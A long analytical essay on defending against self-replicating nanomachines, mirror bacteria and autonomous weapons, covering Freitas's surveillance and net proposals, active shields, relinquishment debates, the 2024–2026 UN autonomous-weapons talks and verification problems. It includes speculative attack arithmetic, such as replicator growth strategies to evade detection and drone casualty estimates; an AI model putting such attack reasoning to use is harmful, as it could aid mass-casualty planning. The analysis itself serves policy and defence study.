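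Drexler also wanted a shield that would protect everyone without threatening anyone, and he used missile defence in space as an example. Most systems that can destroy missiles can also destroy another country's defences, so rivals fear them. He imagined an automatic system that would fire only at a mass launch, could not distinguish one side's missiles from the other's, and was not under the daily control of generals. Other countries could inspect its key parts. Space would then be an obstacle to any attacker. By the same logic, a shield against replicators would attack anything that copied itself in the wild, whoever had made it.

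### Detecting an outbreak

Freitas recommended continuous infrared surveillance from geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. The satellites would track the world's living matter and look for hot spots that grew unusually fast. This surveillance could begin as an extension of the satellites that already study climate and land use, so it needs no nanotechnology. However, fires and factories also create hot spots, so someone would have to investigate each suspicious one.

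Satellites would work best against replicators that copy themselves quickly. With unlimited material within reach, a kilogram of machines that copied themselves every 100 seconds would grow in about 38 minutes into a mass that could warm the planet by 4°C. An outbreak that started in one place would take far longer because it would have to spread.

A patient attacker could avoid both the heat and the delay. The inventor Ray Kurzweil describes a two-stage attack in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* (Kurzweil, 2006). The replicators first spend weeks spreading through the living world, using only one carbon atom in every thousand trillion. By Freitas's estimate of the carbon in living things, that is about one kilogram of machines worldwide. Then they all multiply where they are, consuming the rest in about 50 doublings, or 90 minutes. Heat would slow the last doublings, but no satellite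 would detect the initial kilogram. Mirror bacteria would also be hard to see from space, since they would grow slowly and be no warmer than the bacteria around them.

Freitas therefore wanted a census too, in which tiny machines would sample the land, sea and air. His most ambitious version checks every cell of every plant, animal and fungus about once a year. There are roughly 3 × 10^26 such cells. If a check takes 100 seconds and a year is about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the number of monitoring machines needed is

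3 × 10^26 × 100 / (3 × 10^7) = 10^21

Together, the defensive machines would take up only about 1,000 cubic metres and use ten gigawatts, about 0.1% of the power people used when Freitas wrote. He calculated that they would take about a tenth of a second to find the first replicator in a redwood containing one milligram of replicators.

The census would also detect a much smaller outbreak. Suppose a single replicator starts copying itself every 1,000 seconds, and each copy sits in a different cell. A monitor is likely to find one of them when there are about 20,000, roughly four hours after the start. That would be an excellent warning, but it depends on machines that nobody can build. Freitas's census also leaves out bacteria, which he thought might make up nearly half of all living matter, so replicators could go undetected among them.

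### Telling a replicator from a bacterium

A cubic metre of topsoil contains more than 20 trillion bacteria, and seawater is full of viruses, cells and specks of dead matter about the size of a replicator. Freitas calculated that by the time replicators on the seabed had detectably warmed the water, the lowest millimetre of sea would contain about as many replicators as natural cells. If the replicators spread through the water above, natural cells could outnumber them by many orders of magnitude.

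He expected machines made from minerals to be easy to tell from microbes and grains of rock, which is plausible if nobody has disguised them. But an attacker could give replicators a coating like a bacterium's, and defenders would then have to examine each object more closely or accept more mistakes.

The census would make 10^19 checks per second, so even an error rate of one in a trillion would produce ten million false alarms per second. Keeping false alarms to one a day would require an error rate of at most about one in 10^24. Having two more monitors repeat each check would help. If each of the three makes one mistake in a billion checks, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong together once in 10^27 checks. But monitors running the same software would probably make the same mistakes.

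A monitor that mistakenly destroyed a single cell would do almost no harm. At one mistake per trillion checks, a person would lose about 100 cells a year out of 100 trillion. The danger comes from errors that affect a whole category or set off a bigger response. A faulty update that made every monitor treat a common soil fungus as a replicator could wipe out the fungus worldwide, along with plants that depend on it. A disguised replicator would make such errors more likely, because it would pressure defenders to broaden their definition of an enemy.

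### Reaching the replicators in time

Marlow rejected using nuclear weapons against an outbreak because a missile might arrive too late, the president would have no time to confirm the report, and the blast could carry surviving replicators to new places. A bomb also could not easily reach replicators deep underground or under the sea. He concluded that the defenders would already have to be wherever an outbreak could begin.

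His own proposal, the "superswarm", would fill the air, oceans and ground with defensive machines, each constantly broadcasting an all-clear signal. If the signals in one area stopped or weakened, the surrounding machines would attack and multiply. Jamming the signals would trigger this response rather than prevent it. But a forest fire would also stop the signals, so the swarm would have to determine whether it was under attack before it started taking nearby material apart to make more machines.

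Freitas preferred defenders that could not copy themselves. In a comment quoted by Kurzweil, he wrote that surveillance and resources placed in advance, including factories that could quickly make more defenders, should be enough. Kurzweil agreed about the early stages, but expected that defenders would eventually need to replicate on the spot, as immune cells do, because threats would become more varied and complex.

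Freitas's choice to build defenders in factories is much safer. A defender that multiplies outdoors is itself a free-living replicator, and a fault in it could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Factories could also increase the number of defenders exponentially, and people could switch the factories off. However, delivering the defenders takes time, and the delay matters more the faster the replicators grow.

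### How large a force it takes

Freitas gave a simple condition for stopping a population from growing. Suppose that defenders and replicators weigh the same, and that each defender takes a time t_destroy to find and disable one replicator. A mass M_defence of defenders then removes M_defence/t_destroy per second. Replicators with replication time τ add M_replicators/τ per second. The defenders can hold the population constant if

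M_defence ≥ (t_destroy/τ) × M_replicators

If a defender needs 10 seconds to deal with a machine that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, the defenders need only 1% of the replicators' mass, so 1,000 tonnes of defenders could hold back 100,000 tonnes of replicators.

This balance is unstable. If there were 90,000 tonnes of replicators, the same defenders would destroy them all in about 38 minutes, because the population would make fewer replacements as it shrank. But 110,000 tonnes would grow to about 200,000 tonnes in the same time, and the growth would keep accelerating. An hour's delay, with the replicators growing unopposed, would multiply the force needed by about 37.

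The ten seconds also has to include the search. Ten seconds might be realistic in a dense swarm, where the next replicator is always close by, but survivors get harder to find as their numbers fall. If the search takes three hours, the defenders need nearly 11 times the replicators' mass. When only one gram of replicators is left, about eleven grams of defenders would have to cover every place where it might be.

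Heat should be less of a problem for the defenders than for the replicators because, as Freitas pointed out, disabling a machine or shutting it in a bag should take far less energy than building one.

### A net for the whole atmosphere

Freitas's airborne, solar-powered "grey dust" would be among the hardest replicators to reach. He proposed catching it in a net that covered the Earth. Each one-cubic-micrometre defensive robot would carry a folded piece of net about a tenth of a millimetre across. The fibres would be one nanometre thick and the holes 460 nanometres wide, narrow enough to catch the 550-nanometre replicators in his main example.

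Covering the Earth once would take 4.4 × 10^22 robots weighing 88,000 tonnes, or 88 kilograms from each of a million launch sites. The robots would rise above the dust, spread their pieces of net and fly down at ten centimetres per second. If all the air were at ground-level pressure, it would form a layer about 8.5 kilometres deep, so one sweep would take

8,500 m / 0.1 m/s = 85,000 seconds

or about 24 hours. Freitas described the sites as roughly one per town, but they would be only 23 kilometres apart over the entire planet. About 700,000 of them would have to be at sea.

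The sweep is far too slow to prevent darkness, which would fall about 3.5 hours after the first detection. Freitas thought the defenders would still catch up, because the dust's output would stop rising once it had blocked the sunlight. Most plants would also survive a day or two without sun, so the net could still save them even if it arrived late.

Even at a constant rate of growth, the dust would, on Freitas's figures, produce enough new machines to shade the Earth again every 46 minutes. If the robots set off as soon as the dust had blocked 1% of the sunlight, they would finish about 20 hours after full darkness, by which time the dust would have made about 27 more layers. Each robot's planned bag has room for its share of one layer. Freitas calculated that a robot could in theory hold its share of 28 layers if it turned its whole piece of net into a bag, but that would leave no margin.

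More nets would solve this problem. If 28 nets started at different heights, each would have to sweep only one twenty-eighth of the air, and they would finish in about 50 minutes. That would take 2.5 tonnes of robots per site instead of 88 kilograms. Defenders could therefore still catch up, as Freitas concluded, but they would need a much larger fleet than he described. Freitas also mentioned a faster type of filter that could process all the air in about 15 minutes but would need 10,000 times as much net, or 44 million tonnes.

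The net is also designed for one size of replicator. The tougher machines that Yudkowsky had in mind might be only 200 nanometres across and would fly through the holes. A mesh fine enough to stop them would need more than twice as much fibre.

### Cleaning up

Animals would have breathed in some of the dust, so catching it in the open air would not remove all of it. Freitas estimated that when the dust was blocking 1% of sunlight, each person's lungs would contain about 10,000 of the machines, each bird about 40, and all the world's insects together about 10^16. He suggested quarantining or inspecting insects and birds as they passed through the net. If the machines in the insects escaped after the sweep and were already spread around the world, they could darken the sky again in about 20 hours.

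A defence would also need to remove disabled machines, since they would block as much light as working ones. Freitas calculated that a machine of the size in his main example would take 16 years to fall ten kilometres through still air. Rain would bring most of them down much sooner.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, expected even one outbreak to be expensive to clean up and thought the work might severely disrupt the area. It was especially concerned about outbreaks in the air and oceans. Burning or digging up a few hectares of forest may be justified if it destroys every replicator there, but nobody could do the same to an ocean.

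### Building first and destroying later

Freitas thought that if both sides had equally good technology, defenders would have three advantages over replicators that were still multiplying. The first is preparation, since defenders can make huge numbers of machines in advance and put them in position. The second is efficiency, since the replicators have to copy themselves while hiding or fighting, but the defenders only have to attack. The third, which he called leverage, is that destroying a complicated machine usually takes less time, energy and material than building it.

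A malicious attacker could get round most of the defenders' advantages by letting the replicators multiply quietly before switching them from copying to killing. Freitas conceded that after that switch, only preparation would remain fully effective. The attacking machines would no longer have to divide their effort between copying themselves and attacking. Leverage would also partly favour the attackers, because a tree is much easier to kill than to grow.

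He calculated that about five trillion machines, each two micrometres across and together weighing some 40 grams, could kill a person in one second by drilling through the body. One milligram of them would take about 60 years. A defence would therefore have plenty of time if it found the machines at one milligram, but none if it waited for the attack. Meeting the condition for holding the population steady would not help at that point, because a population that has stopped growing can still do enormous harm.

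An autonomous army is already in this second stage when it attacks. Its drones don't have to build anything, so defenders can rely only on what they have prepared, mainly interceptors and shelters. Efficiency and leverage help defenders only while the factories are still making the weapons. As Freitas noted, one small bomb can destroy a large bomb-making factory.

### Nanotechnology against an army

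Molecular manufacturing could help defend a city by producing interceptors quickly. Suppose a city wants 100,000 interceptors weighing two kilograms each, and has a one-tonne molecular factory that can make its own weight in 1,000 seconds. If the factory first doubles in size six times, it can finish all 200 tonnes of interceptors about two and a half hours after it starts. If production takes 100 megajoules per kilogram, however, the factory would need more than six gigawatts by the end. With one gigawatt, the job would take between six and seven hours.

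That would still be very fast, but the attacker could have the same factories. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the technology would probably make it much easier to develop new weapons and to produce them quickly and cheaply "with an extremely small manufacturing base". Defenders would then lose one of their best opportunities, bombing the factories, because an army could be built in a few small, inconspicuous buildings.

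Molecular manufacturing might make an autonomous army harder to stop because defenders would have much less warning, even though they could produce interceptors faster. An active shield could restore some of that warning by monitoring small factories as well as wild replicators, but it would then be monitoring a great deal of ordinary industry.

### The NanoShield proposal

The Lifeboat Foundation, which promotes protection against threats to humanity's survival, tried to turn these ideas into a programme. Michael Vassar and Freitas wrote its NanoShield proposal in 2006, partly in response to Drexler's warning and Freitas's study of ecophagy. In January 2008 the foundation opened a fund for the proposal. In Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008), spokesman Philippe Van Nedervelde said that it would not soon be paying for "massive utility fog curtains or orbiting laser platforms".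 Utility fog is a proposed material made of tiny robots that hold on to one another.

The fund had the much more modest goal of paying for Freitas's $30,000 "thermal censorship" study. If the study showed that diamond replicators couldn't multiply outdoors, Freitas expected defence to become much easier. An outbreak could then never grow beyond the machines somebody had released, so the defenders would no longer be racing against exponential growth. $30,000 was a very low price for information that could rule out a whole class of replicators.

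The foundation's judgement of the danger deserves more scepticism. In *Lifeboat Foundation overstating nanotech dangers*, a post on the Foresight Institute's website, Salsbury called the foundation's language alarmist and objected to its describing grey goo as inevitable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson turned down a place on the foundation's scientific advisory board, explaining in *Missing the boat* that he generally distrusted predictions about specific future technologies, especially ones that a science fiction writer would think of. The chemistry study would be useful whether or not grey goo was likely, so neither criticism affects the case for it.

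### Joy's objection

Bill Joy had read Freitas's proposals and thought the defence might be as harmful as the machines it was meant to stop. In late 2000 he called a shield of this kind "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it".

Freitas and Merkle replied that trying to block the research would leave everyone worse off. Responsible groups would stop while others carried on in secret, so the weapons would arrive without any defences. They noted that by 2003 Joy himself wanted to "give the good guys a head start". This is a good argument for studying defences, but it doesn't answer Joy's objection, because a shield could be the only protection available and still be too dangerous to switch on.

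Joy and others feared that a shield against self-replicating machines might attack the world it was supposed to protect, as an immune system attacks the body in an autoimmune disease. Kurzweil pointed out that nobody would give up their immune system to avoid that risk, because they would soon die of infections. He also compared the shield to antivirus software, which programmers had built up gradually as new computer viruses appeared. The damage from viruses had remained small compared with the benefits of computers.

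Both comparisons leave out the scale of a possible failure. An autoimmune disease affects one person, and immune systems have had hundreds of millions of years of testing. A worldwide shield could fail everywhere at once, and its designers could not test it on another planet first. Antivirus programmers can learn from successful attacks because people can wipe an infected computer and restore their files, but nobody could restore the biosphere from a backup.

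Freitas's own calculations give Joy's objection some support. To protect one person, he proposed about 100 billion monitoring machines that would examine every cell once a day. In his formula for an attack on the body, the time needed to kill is inversely proportional to the square of the number of machines. Five trillion machines could kill a person in a second, so the monitors, a fiftieth as many, would take 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes. This assumes that the monitors carry the same drills and fuel as the attackers. Engineers could leave those out, but then the monitors could only raise the alarm.

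Marlow's superswarm had the same problem. He gave it no central command, so that its healthy parts could attack any part that malfunctioned or fell into hostile hands. But he admitted that if the swarm went wrong on a large scale, "there will be no stopping it". A fault in the machines' shared software would be that kind of failure. He called the plan "clearly insane", but thought that not carrying it out was probably more insane.

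A less dangerous shield would separate detection from force, using monitors that could only report and stored defenders that could not copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle compared the response to an accident with firefighting, which ranges from household extinguishers through sprinklers and fire engines to aircraft. Most of that equipment stays in storage until there is a fire. Such a shield would make a mistake much less destructive, but it would also respond more slowly. It might handle a leak from one laboratory well, while an attack like the one Kurzweil described could be nearly over before the defenders arrived.

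### Who would control it

A shield has to exist before the first dangerous replicator, but building one probably requires the same technology. Marlow considered this a severe disadvantage of every option he could foresee, including his own. He expected the danger to be greatest when working nanotechnology was new. Whoever was ahead at that point would have to use that lead to build defences.

The defence would also need access to the whole world, because replicators could multiply unobserved in any country that refused to admit monitors. Monitoring would be intrusive even in countries that agreed to it, because dangerous work might fit inside a small building. The Foresight Institute doubts that homes could remain completely private.

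The institute suggests a system that works like a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else about a bag. Sensors would encrypt their recordings, and the system would release only information that matched criteria everyone had agreed on beforehand. It would be hard to prove that the rest stayed secret, because outsiders can't easily check a system designed to hide its data.

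Drexler's built-in limits on a shield could be dropped, because any country able to build a shield with them could also leave them out. A discouraging precedent is ThinThread, a prototype that William Binney worked on as a senior official at the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency. It would have kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to link them to a serious crime. According to Foresight Institute, the government cancelled it and eventually used a system without those protections.

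Foresight Institute proposes several shields under different owners, each watching the others, so that if one misbehaved, the rest would together be strong enough to stop it. This is better than trusting one government or company, but it requires the shields to stay roughly equal in strength. The shields would also need robots to enforce their decisions, and a shield that could defeat any country's autonomous army would itself be an extremely powerful autonomous army. The institute admits to a "great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover".

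Getting to a balanced system could be more dangerous than running one. If one country were about to switch on its shield, its rivals might worry that it would use the shield to stop them from completing theirs. They would then have a reason to attack first, even if nobody wanted a war. Switching on all the shields together would avoid this, but each government would have to trust that the others had not started early. The Foresight Institute writes that it has "no simple answer to this problem."

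## Preventing the weapons from being built

The world would not need a shield against replicators if nobody built dangerous ones. Engineers could design replicators that stop working outside the factory, governments could ban the dangerous kinds, or scientists could give up the research. Fewer options exist for autonomous weapons, because armies already have such weapons and giving up the research would come too late to prevent them.

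### Machines that need a signal

Von Neumann's self-copying machine carries its own instructions. In the 1990s Ralph Merkle suggested leaving them out. In his "broadcast architecture", an ordinary computer stores the plan and sends it out one step at a time, for example as pulses of pressure in the liquid around the machines. All the machines receive and carry out each step at the same moment, and none has enough memory for the whole plan. A machine that leaked into a river would do nothing, because it would no longer receive instructions.

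Leaving out the plan also saves space. Merkle estimated that a full description of Drexler's replicator would take about 100 million bits. If storing each bit took ten atoms, the plan would need a billion atoms, as many as Drexler allowed for the entire machine.

Leaving the plan out of the machine would do little to hinder a determined attacker. The plan is a hundred million bits, about as much data as a few photographs. By the same figures, an attacker who put it back in would double the machine's size and, at the same working speed, its replication time, from 17 minutes to about 33, which is still very fast.

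Engineers could also make each machine depend on a part or fuel that doesn't exist in nature, so that the supply limits the total mass of machines. But this would limit harm only loosely. If the ingredient makes up 1% of each machine, a thief with one kilogram of it could make 100 kilograms of machines, enough to kill 2,500 people by Freitas's estimate of 40 grams per victim.

### The Foresight guidelines and sealed factories

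The Foresight Institute turned these ideas into guidelines after a workshop in California in 1999, and revised them several times over the next seven years. The central rule is that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The institute also recommends broadcast instructions, artificial "vitamins", expiry dates and records of every copy a system makes, and asks developers to share the basic tools only with others who accept the guidelines.

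To keep replicators from evolving, the guidelines suggest encrypting any plan a machine carries so that a single wrong bit scrambles all of it. A copying error would then make the plan unusable instead of producing a slightly different replicator.

In 2003, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, founders of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, proposed that a single international programme develop molecular manufacturing first and then distribute sealed tabletop factories. Each factory would make only products on an approved list and would disable itself if anyone tried to open it. People could have cheap goods without being able to make weapons, and rival programmes would be less necessary.

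The proposal would fail if even one factory were unlocked, because that factory could make others. If each could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, there could be a million in less than six hours, given enough feedstock and power. The proposal also gives enormous power to whoever keeps the approved list, and it does nothing to stop a government from declining the sealed factories and developing its own.

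Design rules help prevent accidents because most people who might cause one want to avoid it. The rules are nearly useless against an attacker, who can use them to identify which safety features to remove.

### Joy's case for giving up the research

Bill Joy wanted to stop development much earlier. In a 2000 essay, he argued that weapons based on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might require only knowledge, whereas a nuclear bomb requires rare materials and large installations, which governments can guard. A replicator could also make more of itself. A small group could then do as much damage as a state, a danger Joy called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

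If the danger lies in knowledge, guarding factories and materials won't help. Joy concluded that people should limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, a policy he called relinquishment. His main precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up on its own in 1969, before most countries agreed to ban them. He accepted that enforcing relinquishment would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would conflict with privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to swear an oath, as doctors do, and to report colleagues who broke it.

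The precedent gives Joy's argument little support. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspectors, and Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

Freitas and Merkle replied that a ban would fail and that it would slow defenders most. Whether it would fail depends on how many groups could do the work. Suppose each group has a 95% chance of obeying a ban, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95^10, or about 60%, with ten capable groups, and 0.6% with a hundred. A ban therefore has a reasonable chance of working while a technology is difficult but hardly any once it is easy, which supports Joy's wish to act early. Even a ban that eventually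 failed might delay the weapons by some decades.

Their second claim is stronger, since the people who obey a ban are likely to be the ones who would have built defences. But some defensive work, such as satellite surveillance and Freitas's "thermal censorship" study, wouldn't require anyone to build a replicator. How much a ban would hinder defenders depends on how broad it is.

### Narrower bans

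Ray Kurzweil argued for giving up only the most dangerous applications, such as machines able to copy themselves in the wild. Freitas had already made a similar proposal in his study of ecophagy, calling for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with hardware replicators that gather their own materials. He exempted computer simulations, which he considered essential preparation, and biological experiments, because existing laboratory safety rules covered them.

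His moratorium doesn't contradict his objection to relinquishment. The defensive machines he wanted would not copy themselves, so defenders would lose only the chance to practise against real replicators, which Drexler had hoped they would do. Giving up machines with so little commercial or military value would also be a very small sacrifice.

The exemption for biology looks worse now, since it would let through mirror bacteria.

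In 2002 the disarmament researcher Sean Howard proposed an "inner space" treaty to ban weapons of mass destruction at the scale of atoms and molecules. He modelled it on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans weapons of mass destruction from orbit. The model is appealing because governments accepted the 1967 treaty before anybody had stationed such weapons in space, so they had little to give up. But compliance with Howard's treaty could be harder to verify, because a molecular weapons laboratory could look like any other laboratory, while a rocket launch is visible from a great distance.

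### Mirror bacteria as a test

The response to mirror life gives some idea of whether scientists can stop before building something dangerous. In the 2024 warning, 38 scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. They asked governments and institutions not to permit research with that goal, and funders not to pay for it. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Neither recommendation is legally binding.

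Deciding which earlier steps to restrict is harder. The 2024 group did not want to stop work on mirror-image molecules, some of which could make good medicines because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. A mirror ribosome would make long mirror proteins for this purpose cheaply, but it would also be one of the most difficult parts of a mirror cell to build. A ban on only the finished organism would let laboratories legally complete every step but the last, which might then be quick. Banning the ribosome would stop useful research many years before any danger, which is Zhu's objection.

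A ban on mirror bacteria has one practical advantage. Builders would need mirror-image ingredients that are scarce in nature, so the companies that make them could check who was ordering large amounts and why. This control is similar to making an organism depend on an artificial vitamin, but it also applies to builders who haven't agreed to any design rule.

Almost everything else about the case also favours prevention. Few laboratories have the necessary skills, no army seems to want the product, and several of the people best able to make it are campaigning against it. Success here would support narrow, early bans like the one Freitas proposed. It would be much weaker evidence that a ban on autonomous weapons would work, because armies want them, dozens of countries can make them, and soldiers already depend on them.

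### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments mainly discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary weapons. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. But members decide by consensus, so one government can block a new rule.

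From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) met formally for 30 days to discuss what an agreement might contain. Its working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), starts with a definition much like the usual one. A later draft also contained detailed rules that prohibited using any autonomous weapon whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit as the laws of war require, and that called for realistic testing and human judgement and control.

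The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, supported that draft but wanted two more rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A bus can become a civilian object in a way that a tank does not. It can be a lawful target while carrying soldiers, but it may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon strikes.

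These rules would directly address the danger of massacre, because a weapon that attacks only tanks is poorly suited to killing a city's population. They would do much less to prevent nuclear escalation. A swarm sent to destroy another country's nuclear forces could comply with both rules, because missiles and military radars are military by nature.

On 4 September 2026, the group adopted by consensus a final report that contained neither rule. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes and deletions at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human control in practice. The group's chair still called the result "monumental", and the American delegate praised its definition and its treatment of human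 judgement.

At the review conference in Geneva in November, governments had to decide whether to turn the report into a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept the conference from starting formal treaty negotiations. Instead, on 21 November, governments gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will not decide whether it should be binding until it has been drafted.

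The main powers' positions, taken from their statements in September and from JURIST's account of the conference, are not equally far apart:

| Country | What it accepts | What it refuses or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | More work on how existing law applies, and voluntary exchanges about national practice | Prefers non-binding norms to immediate treaty prohibitions |
| Russia | Human control, in whatever form each state chooses | Sees no convincing case for new restrictions |
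| China | Further development of rules under the convention | Did not say in September whether they should be binding |
| India | The agreed text as a foundation for more discussion | Opposes rules that impede research or stigmatise the technology |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support | Did not ask in September for treaty negotiations |
| France | Negotiations on a future instrument | Willing to consider another mandate if others disagree |

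Turkey went further than most and told the experts that their work should not become a step towards a binding agreement, according to another United Nations transcript. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, but Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward.

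The Swiss description is fair to the diplomats, because the new mandate is to draft an instrument, while the old one was only to list its possible contents. But two more years is a long time in drone warfare, where Russia and Ukraine have each changed the balance within months.

The willing countries could also negotiate a treaty outside this convention, as countries did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 after the convention had produced only partial limits. The ban led to the destruction of tens of millions of stored mines, but the United States, Russia, China and India never joined, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage some countries from buying them, but it would not bind the states most able to build an autonomous army. South Africa and South Korea have also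 warned against splitting the talks between forums.

### American rules

The United States has its own policy, Pentagon Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates it to 2012, with an update in January 2023. The directive sets rules for designing and testing autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them. The rules are somewhat like the Foresight guidelines, except that they are backed by a military chain of command.

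The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists some of the requirements: the armed forces must test a weapon's hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily. People must also be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to a summary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023).

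The best-known requirement is human judgement over the use of force. According to Congressional Research Service (2026), a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously without anyone approving each attack. An officer who launches a swarm and lets it choose every target could satisfy the requirement. This helps explain why so many governments could accept the phrase "human judgement and control" in Geneva. Russia can also accept the phrase because it wants each state to decide what control means.

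The policy is also easier to change than a treaty. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Congress has mainly asked to be kept informed. Under the laws described in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These reports could reveal a rapid build-up, at least to Congress, but they wouldn't limit it.

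Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to build uncrewed weapons faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo issued nine days after the Geneva conference ended. It sets a deadline of 7 January for sending the president a nominee to lead the new command, whose mission includes working with industry to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed weapons. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the legislation.

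### What inspectors could check

A government is unlikely to give up a useful weapon unless it can tell whether its rivals have done the same. With autonomous weapons, this is extremely difficult to check. A drone that a pilot steers by video and one that picks its own targets can have the same motors, camera and computer, so the owner could turn the first into the second after an inspection by installing new software. CSIS argues that the autonomy may not even be in the drone, because software elsewhere can combine sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike.

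Random checks would help only a little. If a fraction *f* of an arsenal breaks the rules and inspectors examine *n* weapons at random, the chance that they miss every violation is

(1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of a million drones break the rules, inspectors need to check only 300 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This assumes that they can recognise a violation, that the owner shows them the whole arsenal, and that nothing changes after they leave. But inspectors cannot reliably recognise violations in software, the owner can change the software later, and a warehouse full of small drones is easy to hide.

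A replicator programme could be even harder to find. Making material for nuclear weapons takes reactors or enrichment plants, but work on a first replicator might need only a few rooms and the microscopes and computers of an ordinary university laboratory. Inspectors would have to rely on unusual purchases, published research and informants, as Joy recognised when he asked scientists to report one another.

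Physical limits are easier to check than limits on software. The obvious one is a cap on the number of small drones, since an army would need vast quantities of them to kill on a catastrophic scale. Inspectors couldn't count them precisely, because farmers, film crews and hobbyists buy similar machines. If a country made 10 million drones a year and inspectors' estimates were off by 10%, it could hide a million. Under the "moderate losses" assumptions used earlier, those could kill about 50,000 people. A cap might therefore prevent a global catastrophe but still allow an attack that kills tens of thousands.

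Limits on size and range are more promising. A drone that can fly 1,000 kilometres needs a large body and a lot of fuel, and its factory may be visible from space. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched them destroy nearly 2,700 missiles and didn't need to know what software the missiles ran. A similar limit on long-range attack drones would make it harder to send a swarm to another continent, but a truck or cargo ship could still carry short-range drones close to a city. Ukraine used trucks this way to attack Russian air bases. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, so detecting a violation doesn't guarantee that anyone can correct it.

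A ban on autonomous weapons targeting people is harder to check in advance but easier to investigate afterwards. Investigators can establish who died and recover wreckage, but they may be unable to tell whether a pilot or a program chose the victim unless the weapon kept a record that its owner could not alter. Governments could require such records and treat a missing one as a violation. Banning all attacks on people by small armed drones, including piloted ones, would avoid the problem, but no army that relies on these drones at the front would agree to that.

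Governments could also agree to keep large autonomous weapons a set distance from each other's missile silos and early-warning radars. This would give leaders more time to decide whether they were under nuclear attack, which would benefit both sides even if they trusted each other about nothing else. Satellites and coastal radar could detect many violations, especially by ships and large aircraft, and inspectors would not need to read anyone's software. The agreement would not protect civilians in a besieged city.
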